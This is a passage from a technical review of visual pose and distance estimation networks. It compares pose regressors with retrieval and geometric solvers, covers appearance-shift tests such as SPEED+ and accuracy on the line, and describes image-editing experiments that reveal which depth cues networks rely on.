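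In recordings of more general camera motion, the two networks did well in some areas, such as where the test path crossed the training path. Elsewhere they placed the camera near training positions from which the scene looked similar. When the training images came from several parallel lines, both networks placed the test cameras close to those lines and did not interpolate properly between them or extrapolate beyond them. Extra photographs of one end of a street may therefore not improve position estimates at the other end.

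Denser coverage reduces the error. In one experiment, Sattler and colleagues rendered a shop front from a 3D model and increased the number of training images from 203 to 9,412, all within 3 m of the original camera positions. MapNet's median position error fell from 1.07 m to 0.33 m, and PoseNet's from 1.19 m to 0.68 m. Active Search had an error of 0.01 m with the original 203 images.

Kadosh, Moses and Shamir (2019), in *On the Role of Geometry in Geo-Localization*, trained a network on views of an untextured 3D model of Berlin from a regular grid of camera poses. They tested it at the midpoints, as far as possible from the training poses, and counted an output as correct if it fell in the same grid cell as the true pose. For images of building edges and walls, the share of correct outputs rose from 65% to 87% when they halved the spacing between camera positions, although the smaller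 cells made the test stricter. They tested only interpolation because they did not expect correct positions outside the area covered by the grid.

### Comparison with image retrieval

Image retrieval is a much simpler way to estimate a camera pose. A program finds the training photograph most similar to the new one and returns its pose. Sattler and colleagues argue that pose regressors have more in common with retrieval than with geometric methods such as Active Search. Let J be a training image of the same part of the scene, and let Δⱼ be the difference between the weights for I and for J. Then

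ĉ(I) = ĉ(J) + Δ₁c₁ + … + Δₙcₙ

The network's position estimate for a new image is its estimate for a training image J plus an offset, while retrieval uses the position of J with no offset. Any function's output can be written as its output for another input plus a difference, so this equation alone can't show whether the network behaves like retrieval, and the measured errors are better evidence.

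The retrieval method in the comparison was DenseVLAD, which summarises each image by a handcrafted list of numbers and needs no training on the scene. A second version interpolated between the poses of several similar images. At King's College in Cambridge, the interpolated version had a median position error of 1.48 m, compared with 0.99 m for an improved PoseNet and 1.07 m for MapNet. At a shop front in the same city, its error was the lowest, at 0.90 m, compared with 1.05 m for the improved PoseNet and 1.49 m for MapNet.

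Interpolated retrieval had an error of 0.49 m, compared with 1.31 m for the best regressor, on an indoor dataset whose large blank walls and repeating structures should have favored a learned method. Two versions of MapNet did better than retrieval on a 1.1 km driving route but significantly worse on a 9.6 km one. None of the single-image pose regressors published by then consistently beat retrieval.

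Retrieval is a useful baseline for any position regressor. It outputs copies or averages of training positions, so if a network is no more accurate than retrieval, its accuracy isn't evidence that it computes positions in a better way.

### The 2021 reply

In *Reassessing the Limitations of CNN Methods for Camera Pose Regression*, Ng, Lopez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) attribute poor pose regression to the training poses rather than the networks. Their main example is Street, the largest scene in the Cambridge Landmarks dataset, where no earlier regressor had done better than retrieval. They plotted the directions in which the training cameras pointed and found four narrow peaks 90° apart, with no angles in between. Some researchers had attributed the poor results to the scene's size and complexity.

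Two initial experiments tested whether a network could learn the scene at all. The network had a median error of 0.89 m and 1.50° when trained on the real test images and their poses, and 3.54 m and 13.9° when trained on artificial views from the test poses. The retrieval method in the pipeline had an error of 6.42 m and 23.6°. Because the network was trained on the test poses in both experiments, these results show only that it had enough capacity for the scene.

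The full method doesn't use the test poses. It shifts the training cameras at random and uses depth maps to project pixels from real photographs into the view from each new pose. The network takes a new photograph and its nearest match among the training photographs, and outputs the pose of one relative to the other. Adding this to the known pose of the match gives the camera's pose in the scene. One version uses small random shifts and the other uses large ones.

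The table gives median position errors in metres on Cambridge Landmarks.

| Method | King's College | Old Hospital | Shop Facade | St Mary's Church | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseVLAD, nearest image | 2.80 | 4.01 | 1.11 | 2.31 | 5.16 |
| DenseVLAD, interpolated | 1.48 | 2.68 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 15.4 |
| PoseNet, improved version | 0.99 | 2.17 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 20.7 |
| Ng and colleagues, small shifts | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 5.81 |
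| Ng and colleagues, large shifts | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 3.85 |
| Active Search | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.85 |

Averaged over the first four scenes, the new method with large shifts had an error of 0.44 m and 0.89°, much closer to Active Search (0.29 m and 0.63°) than to interpolated retrieval (1.67 m and 4.87°). At King's College, both versions of the new method beat Active Search. On Street, the version with large shifts beat retrieval, but its position error was more than four times that of Active Search.

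The poses of the training images mattered more than their number. In an indoor scene with 4,000 training photographs, Ng and colleagues kept 400 and paired each with one artificial view. The error was 0.11 m, slightly lower than the 0.13 m with all 4,000 real photographs.

Ng and colleagues' reply is consistent with the base-pose algebra but changes the assumption about the training positions. Sattler and colleagues predicted failures when the training cameras had followed one or a few paths, and they accepted that a network with enough data could in principle learn the full relation between image and pose. Artificial views add the directions missing from those paths. Ng and colleagues contradict the claim that regressors stay far behind geometric methods even with abundant data. However, their network also benefits from geometry, since the depth maps used in training come largely from a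 3D reconstruction of the scene.

The second change, from absolute to relative poses, helps because two distant parts of a street may contain similar relative poses, but the network still depends on its training set. Chidlovskii and Sadek (2020), in *Adversarial Transfer of Pose Estimation Regression*, compared relative poses across the Cambridge scenes. Only 8.8% of those in King's College's test set had a nearest neighbour in Old Hospital's training set. Combining the training sets of three other scenes raised the share to only 22.6%. If every relative pose in training is a step forwards, a network can fit them all without representing a step sideways.

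### What direct coordinates, heatmaps and geometric solvers can extrapolate

The form of the output also determines which positions a network can predict correctly. Suppose an image is one pixel high and divided into ten cells, and the convolutional layers have learned to output 1 in the cell that contains a ball and 0 in the other nine. All the training images show the ball in cells 1 to 5.

In a network that outputs coordinates directly, the last layer has a weight wₖ for each cell k and a bias b. If the ball is in cell k, the output is b + wₖ. Training makes this equal to k for the first five cells. The weights w₆ to w₁₀ never change, because their inputs are zero throughout training. If all weights and the bias start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error ends with b = 2.5. The network then outputs 2.5 for a ball in any cell from 6 to 10, even if the earlier layers located the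 ball perfectly.

Nibali, He and colleagues (2018), in *Numerical Coordinate Regression with Convolutional Neural Networks*, make the same argument about a training set in which every object is in the left half of the image. They propose an output layer with no trainable weights, which closely resembles an operation called soft-argmax. The convolutional layers produce a heatmap, with one score zₖ for each cell. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the cells' coordinates xₖ:

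pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

x̂ = Σₖ pₖ·xₖ

The coordinates are fixed in advance, so if the convolutional layers give a high score to whichever cell contains the ball, the output is close to 8 for a ball in cell 8, even though training never included that position. Convolutional layers make this possible, as in Dulberg and Cohen's experiment with moving shapes.

A weighted average of coordinates can't lie outside the heatmap, so the output is wrong for an object beyond the edge of the image. If two similar balls appear in cells 2 and 8 with equal scores, the output is about 5, where there is no ball. Nibali and colleagues point out that training penalises stray peaks because they shift the average, but this doesn't protect against stray peaks caused by an object that never appeared in training.

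A weak response to the object can also cause a large position error. Suppose a heatmap has 56 × 56 cells, and every cell has a score of zero except the one at the object. If that cell has a score of 10, it receives 88% of the total weight and the output lies close to the object. If an unfamiliar appearance lowers the score to 5, the cell receives only 4.5% and the output moves almost to the centre of the image. This resembles the regression towards the training mean described earlier, except that the heatmap's coordinates determine the point the output moves towards.

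A heatmap also gives a position in the image, not a distance in metres. To obtain a camera pose, a system can locate several keypoints whose 3D positions it knows, such as the corners of a runway in an aircraft landing system, and pass them to a geometric solver. The solver's task is called the perspective-n-point problem, or PnP. If Xᵢ is the 3D position of keypoint i and uᵢ is the pixel where the network found it, a common formulation is to find the rotation R and translation t that minimise

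Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − π(R·Xᵢ + t)‖²

where π is the camera's projection from 3D points to pixels. Because some matches may be wrong, solvers usually try many small random subsets of them and keep the pose that agrees with the most matches, a procedure called RANSAC.

The PnP formula does not use the training positions. Take two marks 3 m apart on a wall directly facing a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If they are w pixels apart in the image, the wall is 3,000/w metres away. Suppose all the training images were taken 2 m to 10 m from the wall, where w runs from 1,500 down to 300. At 15 m, w is 200, and the formula gives the right distance as long as the network finds both marks. But precision declines with distance. A one-pixel error in w changes the estimate by 7 or 8 cm at 15 m and by about 1.2 m at 60 m.

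The solver therefore makes the network's problem easier, but the keypoint network must still recognise the marks when they are smaller or seen from an unfamiliar angle, and the 3D positions and camera settings must be correct. Active Search failed or gave inaccurate poses when the test image contained a wall that no training image showed.

### Newer pose regressors and geometry networks

*Video Understanding*, a 2026 survey, still largely agrees with Sattler and colleagues. According to the survey, networks that output absolute poses often trail methods based on matching, and may behave like retrieval unless they have dense viewpoint coverage or strong prior knowledge of the scene. Networks that output relative poses often generalize better to new scenes. Two systems from late 2024 show how much each approach has improved.

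In *Adversarial Exploitation of Data Diversity Improves Visual Localization*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) kept the absolute output and focused on the training images. They built a 3D model of each scene from its photographs and used it to quickly render new views with different camera poses and lighting. On the first four Cambridge scenes in the table above, their network's average error was 0.56 m and 1.28°. GLACE, which predicts the 3D scene point behind each pixel and then uses a PnP solver, had an error of 0.12 m and 0.3°. When Li and colleagues refined their network's output by matching and PnP, its position error fell to 0.12 m, the same as GLACE's.

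The network was also tested on a building from the earlier study by Sattler and colleagues. The test path passed through two regions with no training photographs, and the network still placed the cameras close to their true positions, an improvement on PoseNet and MapNet. However, the artificial training views included large displacements, with settings of 3.5 m and 60°, so these regions were more familiar to the network than they would have been from the photographs alone. Errors were high when smaller rotations left little overlap between the training and test views.

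In a second test, Li and colleagues removed every real and artificial training view within a certain distance and angle of the test camera, then gradually widened this gap. In the Shop Facade scene, the median error was 33 cm with no gap and 32 cm with a gap of 20 cm and 1°. It rose to 40 cm with a gap of 30 cm and 1.5°, and to 49 cm with a gap of 80 cm and 2.5°. The network could therefore handle small gaps, but training views still surrounded them, so the test doesn't show what happens beyond the edge of the training area.

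Geometric solvers are not always more accurate than regressors. Li and colleagues trained several methods on 246 daytime photographs of Aachen and tested them on 13 taken at night. GLACE, which uses a geometric solver, had a median position error 3.7 times that of their regressor, presumably because the solver received poor matches. Both methods had large errors, and the test set was very small.

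In *Reloc3r*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one relative pose network for all scenes, using about eight million image pairs. On Cambridge Landmarks, which it was not trained on, its average error over the same four scenes was 0.38 m and 0.52°. This is better than the result of Ng and colleagues, who trained a separate network for each scene. Reloc3r still needs photographs of the new scene with known poses, and it retrieves the ten most similar ones for each test image. So although the scene is new to the network, the test camera may be close to one of the known poses.

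For each image pair, Reloc3r's network outputs the relative rotation and the direction from one camera to the other, but not the distance between them. Each retrieved photograph thus defines a line on which the new camera must lie, and the system calculates the point closest to all these lines. When Dong and colleagues trained a version that also output the distance, its relative poses were less accurate.

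PoseNet and MapNet failed off the training line in the 2019 case, whereas Reloc3r fails on it. If the retrieved cameras stand on a straight line and the new camera is 2 m to the side, the lines from the retrieved cameras meet at the new camera, so Reloc3r can calculate its position. If the new camera is on the same line as the others, all the lines coincide and there is no unique meeting point, which Dong and colleagues report as a failure case. An engineer can predict both this failure and that of PoseNet and MapNet from the camera positions.

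The network also appears to have learned to match corresponding patches of the two images. Dong and colleagues trained it only on poses, but found that several of its layers link such patches. Ding, Wang and colleagues had already argued in *Improving the generalization of network based relative pose regression* (2020) that matching is what transfers between scenes. Earlier networks passed the two images' features directly to the last layers, so their outputs depended on feature values specific to the training scenes. A score for how well two patches match depends much less on what the patches show.

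Results on unfamiliar kinds of scene are more mixed. Dong and colleagues scored relative pose estimates out of 100, with higher scores when more errors fell well below 5°. On indoor scenes, Reloc3r scored 34.8 and MASt3R, a large network that matches pixels and reconstructs 3D points, scored 28.0. On aerial footage from a dataset that Reloc3r wasn't trained on, Reloc3r scored 38.2 and MASt3R scored 52.1. The two networks differ in both training data and outputs, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference caused the reversal.

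Designers of large feed-forward geometry networks, which estimate camera poses and the shape of a scene in one pass, have also adopted relative poses. *TRIG* (2026) describes such a network for vehicles with several cameras, trained with a loss that compares relative poses and separates the fixed arrangement of the cameras from the vehicle's motion. In tests on four driving datasets, this loss produced more consistent geometry than a single loss on all the poses. This supports relative training targets, but the tests didn't measure extrapolation to unfamiliar positions.

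*Cambrian-P* (2026) tests unfamiliar scenes more directly. It adds a camera-pose output to a video-and-language model and compares the model's estimated camera paths on eight first-person video clips with reference paths. The model's training data consisted of indoor and synthetic scenes and did not include these videos. The paper concludes that the model has learned geometry that generalises beyond its training domain. But the videos have no measured camera positions, so the reference paths are estimates from another program, VIPE, and the comparison would not reveal an error that the model and VIPE share.

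## Testing on changed appearance: textures, lighting and the step from rendered to real images

We can predict failures like those of PoseNet and MapNet from the training positions, but these positions contain no information about textures, lighting or camera noise. To find out whether a network fails when these change, we have to test it on images with familiar positions and a new appearance.

### Keeping the positions and changing the rest

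With a renderer, the simplest method is to render each test position y twice, once with an appearance z from the training set and once with a new appearance z′. In the notation used earlier, the two images are g(y, z) and g(y, z′). The true position is the same in both, so any difference between the network's outputs comes from the change in appearance. Photographers can rarely repeat a scene this exactly, but they can take one set of images with familiar appearances and another with new ones, draw the positions for both sets from the same distribution, and compare the average errors.

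A random held-out split can't reveal these failures. If every training image of a taxiway shows dry concrete, every held-out image does too.

Near-duplicates can make the split even less informative. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from automatic wildlife cameras, which take pictures in bursts. A random split put pictures from the same burst in both the training set and the test set. Pretrained networks scored well on the test set, but their scores on pictures from new cameras varied widely. In a later version of the dataset, which split the pictures by date, the two scores were much more closely related. Neighbouring frames of a video from a taxiing aircraft would cause the same problem.

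### Object poses on unfamiliar textures

Miller and colleagues also tested networks that estimate an object's 3D pose. They rendered 18 objects, 16 of them from YCB, a standard collection for robotics research on handling objects. Each image was 128 × 128 pixels and showed one object on a flat surface, with one of 60 surface textures and one of 60 lighting environments.

The 50,000 training images and 10,000 ordinary test images used one group of textures, and another 10,000 test images used a second group with different material properties. The objects, lighting environments and distribution of poses stayed the same. This is a fairly mild test, because the new textures appeared only on the surface under the object, and a network that ignored the background would have passed.

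Each network produced nine heatmaps, one for the object's centre and one for each corner of the box around it. A PnP solver then calculated the pose from these nine keypoints. To score an estimate, Miller and colleagues took m points x on the object's 3D model and compared where the true and estimated poses put them:

ADD = (1/m) Σ ‖(R·x + t) − (R̃·x + t̃)‖

Here R and t are the true rotation and translation, and R̃ and t̃ are the estimates. An estimate counted as correct if this average distance was less than 10% of the object's diameter (2 cm for an object 20 cm across). A network's accuracy is the share of images with a correct estimate.

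The 39 networks ranged from a two-layer network to large segmentation networks. When Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on the new textures against accuracy on the familiar ones, with both axes rescaled, the points lay close to a straight line, which accounted for 97.5% of the variance between networks (R² = 0.975). Doubling the training set to 100,000 images moved networks along the same line.

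### Forecasting accuracy from the line

The rescaling uses the inverse of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. If A is the accuracy on familiar images and A′ the accuracy on images with the new appearance, the line is

Φ⁻¹(A′) = a·Φ⁻¹(A) + b

An engineer measures the accuracy of several networks on both familiar and new images and fits a and b. The engineer can then forecast the next network's accuracy on new images from the ordinary test alone. If a is 0.8 and b is −0.4, a network with 90% accuracy on familiar images should have about 73% on new ones, and one with 95% should have about 82%.

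Fitting the line requires labelled images with the new appearance. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a related pattern in how often networks agree with each other. Measuring agreement needs no labels, but the pattern holds only where the networks' accuracies also follow a line. The forecast also gives only the share of images that fail, so an engineer still doesn't know which ones they are.

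Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line appears. Two classes of inputs are centred at μ and −μ in a space with many dimensions, with normal noise of standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). The shift multiplies μ by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the noise by γ. The new accuracy then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(A′) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(A) + β·(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

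In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero. All the classifiers then lie near one line with slope α/γ.

Under the model, the forecast becomes unreliable when a shift changes a cue that some networks use and others don't, because the last term is then no longer small and differs between networks. Changing the size of the balls, for example, affects networks that follow the size rule but not those that follow the height rule.

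### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found several exceptions themselves, all in classification. Networks that detected tumours with 95% accuracy on tissue images from familiar hospitals were between 50% and 95% accurate on images from a new hospital, where guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-10, adding independent noise to every pixel reduced R² to 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, R² was 0.93, which fits their model.

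Later papers found cases where the relation reverses. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) assembled 1,000 correctly labelled images in the style of CIFAR-10 on which networks with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse. These images were chosen deliberately, so they don't show that such reversals are common. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to produce a negative correlation. They also proved a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier under these conditions.

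### SPEED+

Moving from rendered to real images changes textures, lighting and camera effects at once. This matters for spacecraft that must approach a satellite to repair or remove it, because developers rarely have labelled photographs of the satellite in orbit. For this problem, *SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021) combines 59,960 rendered images of a satellite called Tango with 9,531 photographs of a half-scale model.

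For the photographs, one robot arm held the model and another held the camera in a darkened room. Seven lighting set-ups used diffuse light boxes to imitate sunlight reflected from the Earth, and these produced the 6,740 "lightbox" images. The other three used a strong lamp to imitate direct sunlight and produced the 2,791 "sunlamp" images.

Orientations were spread evenly over all possible rotations. Park and colleagues generated the rendered images afterwards and chose positions that covered those in the photographs, at distances of 2.25 m to 10 m. The laboratory photographs therefore show poses similar to those in the training data of a network trained on the rendered images.

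They trained three networks on 47,966 of the rendered images. SPN combines orientation classes, KRN outputs keypoint coordinates directly, and HigherHRNet outputs keypoint heatmaps. The table gives the mean orientation error, the average angle between the estimated and true orientations. For comparison, two random orientations differ by about 126° on average.

| Network | Held-out rendered images | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
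|---|---|---|---|
| SPN | 7.77° | 65.12° | 92.95° |
| KRN | 3.69° | 44.53° | 80.95° |
| HigherHRNet | 1.51° | 34.71° | 47.75° |

An engineer who had only the first column would have expected HigherHRNet to be off by less than 2°.

A control experiment showed that the laboratory images contained enough information to estimate the satellite's orientation. When Park and colleagues trained KRN on four fifths of the photographs from one lighting group and tested it on the rest, its mean error was 6.15° for lightbox and 5.33° for sunlamp. The much larger errors in the table therefore come mostly from the change in appearance, but these results don't show which aspect of it was responsible. Park and colleagues attribute much of the lightbox error to the satellite model's surface texture, but the photographs also contain infrared markers and mounting holes that the rendered satellite lacks.

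The photographs are also easier than some views in orbit. Park and colleagues removed 469 of the original 10,000 images, including sunlamp images with so much glare that a person couldn't estimate the pose. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) criticises this filtering. The only images from space were 25 photographs from Tango's own mission. KRN's errors on these had roughly the same distribution as its errors on the laboratory images, which supports using the laboratory images as a substitute, though the sample is small.

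### What reduced the errors

Park and colleagues tried two remedies on KRN. The first, style augmentation, gave half of the training images random textures and lowered the mean error to 36.14° for lightbox and 62.85° for sunlamp. The second, DANN, also used the unlabelled laboratory images. It trains an additional classifier to distinguish rendered images from photographs by their features, while training the main network to produce features that the classifier cannot tell apart. The errors were 33.62° for lightbox and 65.37° for sunlamp, about the same as with style augmentation.

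The European Space Agency (ESA) and Stanford University then held a competition, which ran until March 2022. According to *Satellite Pose Estimation Competition 2021*, 36 teams took part. ESA's *Pose Estimation 2021* (2021) lists the winners as TangoUnchained for lightbox and lava1302 for sunlamp. Both used a method like DANN, and lava1302 also used self-training, which trains a network further using its own estimates on unlabelled images as labels. *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes another self-training method.

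As ESA acknowledges, developers would not normally have such images before a mission, so later work concentrated on rendered images alone. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (Park and D'Amico, 2024) describes SPNv3, a heatmap network trained on rendered images with heavily varied textures and other alterations. A medium-sized version would have won the lightbox category. EagerNet, which predicts a point on the satellite's surface for each pixel, did even better, but some of its alterations were designed to imitate the laboratory images.

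*FastPose-ViT* (2025) describes a network that outputs the pose directly, without keypoints or PnP. Its errors were several times those of SPNv3, although both networks were trained on rendered images. Of the three early networks, HigherHRNet had also lost the least accuracy. Both results favour heatmaps with a geometric solver, but the networks also differ in other ways.

In *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Church and Nikolian (2026) report the lowest errors so far. They replaced SPNv3's image encoder with DINOv3, a pretrained vision model with 840 million parameters, and trained a small set of additional weights on rendered images.

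| Network or team | Training images | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoUnchained | rendered, and unlabelled photographs | 3.19° | 4.30° |
| lava1302 | rendered, and unlabelled photographs | 6.66° | 2.73° |
| *FastPose-ViT* | rendered | 12.26° | 18.28° |
| SPNv3, three networks combined | rendered | 2.03° | 3.40° |
| EagerNet | rendered | 1.75° | 2.66° |
| Church and Nikolian, three networks combined | rendered | 1.17° | 1.56° |

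Pretraining alone was not enough. When Church and Nikolian left a 303-million-parameter DINOv3 unchanged and trained only the layers after it, the errors were 15.47° and 24.49°. With the additional weights, the errors fell to 1.90° and 2.26°. A recent encoder with 22 million parameters did worse than an older one of the same size whose weights were all trained, so the improvement seems to depend on size as well as adaptation.

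One reason for caution about these results is that Church and Nikolian chose some settings by comparing errors on the laboratory images, as earlier researchers had done. To check the effect, they used half of the images to choose the settings for combining outputs and tested on the other half. The errors were still 1.22° and 1.52°.

The other problem, which matters more for position, is that SPNv3 and the newest network both receive images cropped around the satellite using its true pose. Park and D'Amico point out that the crop supplies most of the information about relative position, so they expect small position errors and mainly report orientation. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence about orientation than about distance.

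The best version of Church and Nikolian's network had a low average error, but it was wrong by more than 30° on 13 of the 9,531 photographs. Many of these were almost black or full of glare, and the network often confused the satellite with its mirror image.

Park and D'Amico list errors for 31 networks, all trained in the same way, so their results can be used to check whether anything like accuracy on the line holds for spacecraft. Across these networks, mean error on rendered images correlates with mean error in the laboratory at 0.88 for lightbox and 0.89 for sunlamp. The network with the lowest rendered error also had the lowest error in both laboratory groups, so choosing a network by its rendered error would have worked well.

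Forecasts for individual networks would have been less reliable. Two networks had almost equal errors on rendered images, 0.78° and 0.81°, but errors of 9.44° and 17.89° on sunlamp images. For the 25 photographs from space, the correlation is only 0.55. One network with an error of 0.94° on rendered images had an error of 37.88° on these photographs, while another with 0.93° on rendered images had 2.13°.

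### Training for invariance across environments

Style augmentation makes a network less dependent on texture by varying the texture. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead adds a condition to the training objective. It requires data from several environments, such as images from different airports or in different weather. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes the method as learning two parts together, a feature extractor φ and a readout w that turns features into outputs. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

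minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w, such that w ∈ argmin over w′ of Rₑ(w′∘φ) for every e

The network should have a low total loss while using only features for which the same readout is best in every environment.

Suppose one environment contains 20 cm balls and another contains 40 cm balls. The best readout from a ball's width in pixels is 200/width in the first environment and 400/width in the second, so width breaks the condition. The best readout from the height cue is 1,500/y in both, so the height cue satisfies it. If the environments differ only in floor colour, both features satisfy the condition and the method doesn't favour either.

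With both ball sizes in the training set, plain training would also eliminate the size rule, because that rule can't fit all the images. The two methods differ when the reliable cue is imprecise. If the floor is bumpy and most of the training balls are 20 cm wide, plain training will give some weight to width because this lowers the average error. The invariance condition prevents this, but makes the error on the 20 cm balls slightly larger.

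*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares the two methods mathematically, mainly for regression with squared loss. There appear to be no published experiments showing that invariant risk minimization improves position regression from images. The nearest evidence is the KRN comparison, which included DANN, a method that is also meant to learn features that don't depend on the environment, but uses a different condition. DANN did no better overall than training on more varied textures, even though it had access to the unlabelled test images.

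Miller and colleagues cite earlier work on classification in which many robustness methods, including data augmentation, did no better than ordinary training on three natural distribution shifts. For position regressors, SPNv3 and EagerNet are stronger precedents, and both support trying varied training images first. Park and D'Amico caution that such variation does not guarantee that a network will work on images from space, so the tests are still necessary.

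### A procedure for appearance tests

1. List the factors that can change in use while the position stays the same. For a network like TaxiNet, these might include time of day, cloud, wet pavement, tyre marks and dirt on the lens. Give each factor several values, some of them absent from training.

2. Choose a few hundred positions spread over the training range, and render or photograph all of them with a familiar appearance. These images give the baseline error.

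3. Change one factor at a time and keep the positions fixed. Use many different examples of each factor, because 10,000 images with two new textures are mainly a test of those two textures.

4. Change the factors in pairs. Eight factors form only 28 pairs, so this is practical even when testing every combination is not. For a pair A and B, calculate the interaction E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B) + E(baseline), where E is the mean absolute error. If the baseline error is 0.3 m, dusk gives 0.5 m, wet pavement gives 0.6 m and the two together give 2.1 m, the interaction is 1.3 m. Testing each factor separately would have missed most of this error.

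5. For every factor value and pair, report the mean and median absolute error, the average signed error and the share of errors above the tolerance τ. The signed error shows whether the outputs move consistently to one side. Also report the errors separately for different parts of the training range, because a change may be harmless at 3 m and serious at 9 m.

6. State how many positions each result rests on. If none of 300 independent test positions fails, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. Keep some factor values out of all design decisions and test on them only once, after choosing the final network.

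## Editing images to find which cue the network uses

An appearance test measures how much the error grows when the lighting or a texture changes, but it doesn't identify which rule the network applies to the image. An engineer who knows the rule can predict the error for scenes nobody has photographed. One way to find the rule is to edit images so that two cues imply different positions, then see which position the network outputs.

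### Making two cues disagree

The test starts with a list of cues from which the network could compute the position. Van Dijk and de Croon took theirs from research on human vision: an object's position in the image, its apparent size, the way near objects hide far ones, texture density, the convergence of parallel lines, shading, focus blur and haze. They expected only the first two to matter for obstacles in driving images. The images had too little resolution for texture and blur and covered too short a range for haze, and the remaining cues are less relevant to an obstacle's distance.

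The toy case of the ball gave a distance formula for each of these cues. The camera there was level, so the horizon lay in the middle of the image. If the horizon is instead y_h pixels below the middle, the formula for ground contact becomes

Z = F·Y / (y − y_h)

where F is the focal length, Y the camera's height and y the contact point, as before. The size formula stays the same, with H and h now standing for the object's true height and its height in the image:

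Z = F·H / h

For example, a camera might be 1.65 m above the road with a focal length of 720 pixels. If a car touches the road 60 pixels below the horizon, the ground-contact formula gives a distance of 720 × 1.65 / 60 = 19.8 m. If the car is 1.5 m tall, it is about 55 pixels tall in the image, and the size formula gives the same distance. When the picture of the car is shrunk to half its height without moving its lowest point, the ground-contact formula still gives 19.8 m, but the size formula gives 39.6 m. A network that outputs about 19.8 m for the edited image is using ground contact, and one that outputs about 39.6 m is using size. An output between the two suggests a mixture.

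The same approach works for other outputs. A network like TaxiNet could compute the cross-track error from the edges of the pavement instead of the centre line. To test this, an engineer could render a taxiway with both edges moved 1 m to the left and the centre line left in place. The correct output stays the same, so any change in the network's output is caused by moving the edges.

### Cars pasted into driving scenes

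Van Dijk and de Croon tested four published networks, called MonoDepth, SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner. Each takes one image and outputs a depth map, which contains a distance for every pixel. They differ from a network that outputs a few coordinates, but the distance to a car can be read from the map.

The images came from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes with laser measurements. Van Dijk and de Croon cut out objects, mostly cars, and pasted them into other scenes where the lane was free. They gave each object a relative distance of 1.0 at its original size and place, then increased this in steps of 0.1 up to 3.0. To imitate a change in distance from Z to Z′, they scaled the picture of the object by Z/Z′ and moved its contact point to

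y′ = y_h + (y − y_h)·Z/Z′

In one set of images they changed both the car's size and its position, in another only the position, and in a third only the size. They measured the distance on a flat part of the car's front or rear, because the estimated length of the car might depend on its size in the image. The table shows what each formula gives at a relative distance of 3 and how the networks' outputs changed.

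| What changed | Size formula | Ground-contact formula | Outputs of the four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and position | 3 | 3 | close to the true value, except that LKVOLearner's was too high |
| Position only | 1 | 3 | roughly correct, but somewhat too low for Semodepth and too high for the others |
| Size only | 3 | 1 | no change in distance |

All four networks therefore relied mainly on vertical position. Size had some effect, since MonoDepth's outputs varied more when only the position changed than when both did. But a fixed weighted average of the two formulas can't explain the results, because its output would also have changed in the last row.

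The four networks had different architectures and training methods, so the result isn't specific to one design. A later blog post, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, reproduced the MonoDepth results.

### Camera pitch, roll and height

The ground-contact formula gives the correct distance only if the network uses the right horizon position. Suppose the camera in the example tilts up by 1° and the network doesn't correct for it. Everything in the image moves down by 720 × tan 1°, or about 12.6 pixels. The car's contact point is now 72.6 pixels below the old horizon, so the formula gives 16.4 m instead of 19.8 m.

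The error grows quickly with distance. A car at 59.4 m touches the road only 20 pixels below the horizon, so the same 1° upward tilt reduces the estimate to 36.5 m. With a tolerance of 1 m, this tilt causes a failure for any obstacle more than about 10 m away.

A car's camera pitches slightly as the car drives, which moves the horizon by up to about 10 pixels in ordinary KITTI images. Van Dijk and de Croon measured how much of this tilt MonoDepth corrected for. They fitted a plane to the road in its depth map and extended the plane to infinite distance to find the horizon the depth map implied. For each pixel that the true horizon moved, the implied horizon moved by only 0.60 pixels.

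To test larger tilts, van Dijk and de Croon cropped 194 images at seven different heights, imitating a camera pitch of up to 2° or 3°. All four networks underestimated the change. In their preprint, the slope for MonoDepth was 0.71. The results were similar when they rotated the crops by up to 10° to imitate a rolling camera.

Cropping moves a car and the horizon by the same number of pixels, so y − y_h stays the same. A network that used this difference would estimate the same distance to the car in every crop. The estimated distances changed, which suggests that the networks used the car's position in the image instead of its position relative to the horizon.

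The formula also predicts the error if someone moves the network to a taller vehicle. With the camera at 2 m, the contact point of a car 19.8 m away is 72.7 pixels below the horizon. A network that still uses a camera height of 1.65 m outputs 16.3 m, and all its distances are 17.5% too short.

*CHARM3R* (2025) addresses this problem in networks that detect objects in 3D. It proves that as the camera height changes, the errors in directly regressed distances and in distances calculated from the ground plane trend in opposite directions. Its detector averages the two distance estimates, which improves results at unfamiliar heights. The average is exact only when the two errors are equal and opposite, so it reduces the error without giving the network the correct camera height.

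### One cue behind both success and failure

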